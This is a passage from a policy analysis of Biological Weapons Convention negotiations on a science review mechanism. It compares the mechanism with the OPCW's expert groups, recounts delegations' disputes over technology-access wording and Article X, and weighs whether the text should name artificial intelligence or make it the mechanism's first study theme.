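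The main difference is that the OPCW's Director-General can set up temporary groups of experts without member states having to reach consensus on each one. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the Director-General this power, to be used in consultation with members of the Scientific Advisory Board. The BWC has no comparable official. Its support unit is much smaller, and the October draft would let it serve the expert bodies but not give them assignments.

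Governments could copy part of this arrangement by letting the mechanism's chair create a temporary group unless a majority of states objected. That would be faster, but it would also remove each state's veto under the silence procedure, so Russia and Iran in particular would probably resist it. Both have tried to keep the mechanism's reports under the control of the Review Conference.

Delegates used the OPCW as a direct model for handling conflicts of interest. Panama noted that the OPCW advisory board's rules let a member with a conflict withdraw from the activity concerned. Poland said those rules were stricter than the BWC draft and that it had not seen a state abuse them. India was less confident and mentioned concerns that declarations of conflicts could become political.

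BWC member states could also use the OPCW group's findings. Toxins fall under both treaties, so the group's work on AI and chemistry may help with a question like the one in the example. That work would not replace a BWC study, because the chemical treaty does not cover viruses and bacteria.

### Access in the agreed text

Delegations have already agreed on some of the draft's language about access to technology. On 21 August they agreed on the opening of a paragraph that recalls what earlier Review Conferences said about "restrictions and/or limitations" on transferring technology, materials, equipment and scientific knowledge. They also agreed on a line urging states to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development when they carry out the treaty.

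A government could cite this agreed wording if an exporter refused to supply a biological design tool, since a model is arguably both technology and scientific knowledge. But the wording would not entitle the government to the model, because the exporter could reply that the text protects transfers only for purposes consistent with the treaty.

Delegations could not agree on the next line, under which national rules on transfers would be consistent with the treaty, "including inter alia Article X". Iran, Cuba, Belarus and China supported the reference to Article X because the section is about cooperation. The United States first resisted it, then offered to accept it if another line mentioned Article III, the ban on helping others to acquire weapons. China and Cuba rejected the offer. The dispute was about exports in general, but its outcome would affect how easily states could use the report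 to challenge restrictions on AI.

### Should the text name AI?

In August 2025 delegates argued against naming specific technologies because the text would become outdated. This objection is weaker for the science mechanism than for the treaty itself. Under the October draft, each Review Conference would decide whether to renew the mechanism's mandate, so states could update an outdated reference to AI every five years.

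Neutral wording also makes consensus easier, although no delegate in the accounts of the debate gives this as a reason to leave out AI. India did give this reason for its proposal on transfers, explaining on 18 August that the proposal drew on language from past conferences and used vague wording in place of contested terms. The same approach could work for AI, because a government worried about misuse and one worried about export controls can both accept "emerging and converging technologies". A sentence about the dangers of AI would probably lead to demands for sentences about its benefits and about access.

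In the dispute over Article X, Germany said that mentioning one article diminished the others, and Meyer agreed. India answered that the words "inter alia" ("among other things") prevented that reading, but this did not settle the argument. By the same logic as Germany's, a reference to AI might suggest that synthetic biology mattered less. Negotiators could write "emerging and converging technologies, including inter alia artificial intelligence", but that might not settle an argument over AI either.

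Some governments may also fear that naming AI would draw the BWC into regulating software that has little to do with biology, though no delegation is recorded as making this argument in the debates on the draft. The treaty's scope is a poor reason to avoid the word, because the phrase "relevant to the Convention" already limits that risk and states parties agreed in 2006 that Article I applies to developments in other relevant fields as well as the life sciences.

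The case for naming AI is mainly practical. Naming it would make it harder for governments with other priorities to leave it off the list of topics. Knowing in advance that AI was on the agenda might also lead more governments to nominate someone who understood computing. Each government may send only one expert to the Review Group, and most would otherwise choose a microbiologist or a public health official.

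The Review Conference could get most of these benefits by keeping the permanent text neutral and making AI the mechanism's first theme. Governments would know what expertise to nominate, and a later conference could choose another theme without amending the text, which almost completely resolves the objection about durability. The theme would still need consensus, so a single delegation could block it, but agreeing on a subject for study should be easier than agreeing on a permanent description of its risks and benefits.

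A theme as broad as "artificial intelligence" could still lead to a vague report. The conference would do better to ask about particular uses, such as protein design or the screening of DNA orders, and to cover benefits and access as well as risks. Delegations that want more technology would then have a reason to support the study, and the experts would have a question they could answer in the few days available.
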